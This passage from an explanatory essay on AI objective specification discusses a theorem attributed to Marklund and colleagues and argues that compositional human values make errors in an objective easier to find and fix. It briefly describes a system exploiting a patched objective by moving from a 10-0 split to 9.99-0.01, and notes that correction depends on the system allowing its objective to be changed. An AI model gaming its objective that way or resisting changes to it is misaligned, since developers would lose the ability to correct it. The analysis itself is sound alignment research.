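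That would be easy to supply, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be too large to meet in practice. In their coding example, an outcome is a whole history of requests, data and logs. They suggest that describing one safe history could take terabytes, and that the objective would need to cover millions or billions of them in case some proved unattainable.

The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version sorts outcomes into known groups whose members are all equally good, but still assumes that the value of one group reveals nothing about the value of any other group. Compositional values violate both assumptions, because judgements of some combinations predict the value of others. So if human values are compositional, the theorem doesn't show that a safe objective is unattainable.

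With an additive rule, the condition of the 2e proof can also hold for outcomes that nobody has checked. If there are ten components and each score is within 0.1 of the true one, the total for any outcome is within 1 of its true value. A system that maximises the total then loses at most 2, even if it chooses a combination that nobody has seen. This holds only if the list of components is complete and the true rule is additive.

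If wholes have ten components with four levels each, a wrong score for one level gives 262,144 wholes the wrong value. Correcting that score corrects all of them. If the objective instead listed a separate value for each whole, developers would have to find and correct each error.

The same applies to a missing component. Suppose a system spends everything on a, and people judge the result worthless. If their values are compositional, comparing a few other splits should reveal that b is missing, and adding it to the objective in the right way corrects how the objective scores every split. If the developers only mark the split of 10 and 0 as bad, the system can move to 9.99 and 0.01, which is almost as bad.

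Compositionality therefore makes single errors easier to locate and correct, but not harmless. The rule a × b is simple, yet omitting b from the objective still destroys all the value. The developers can add b only if they notice the problem before the budget runs out and the system lets them change its objective.
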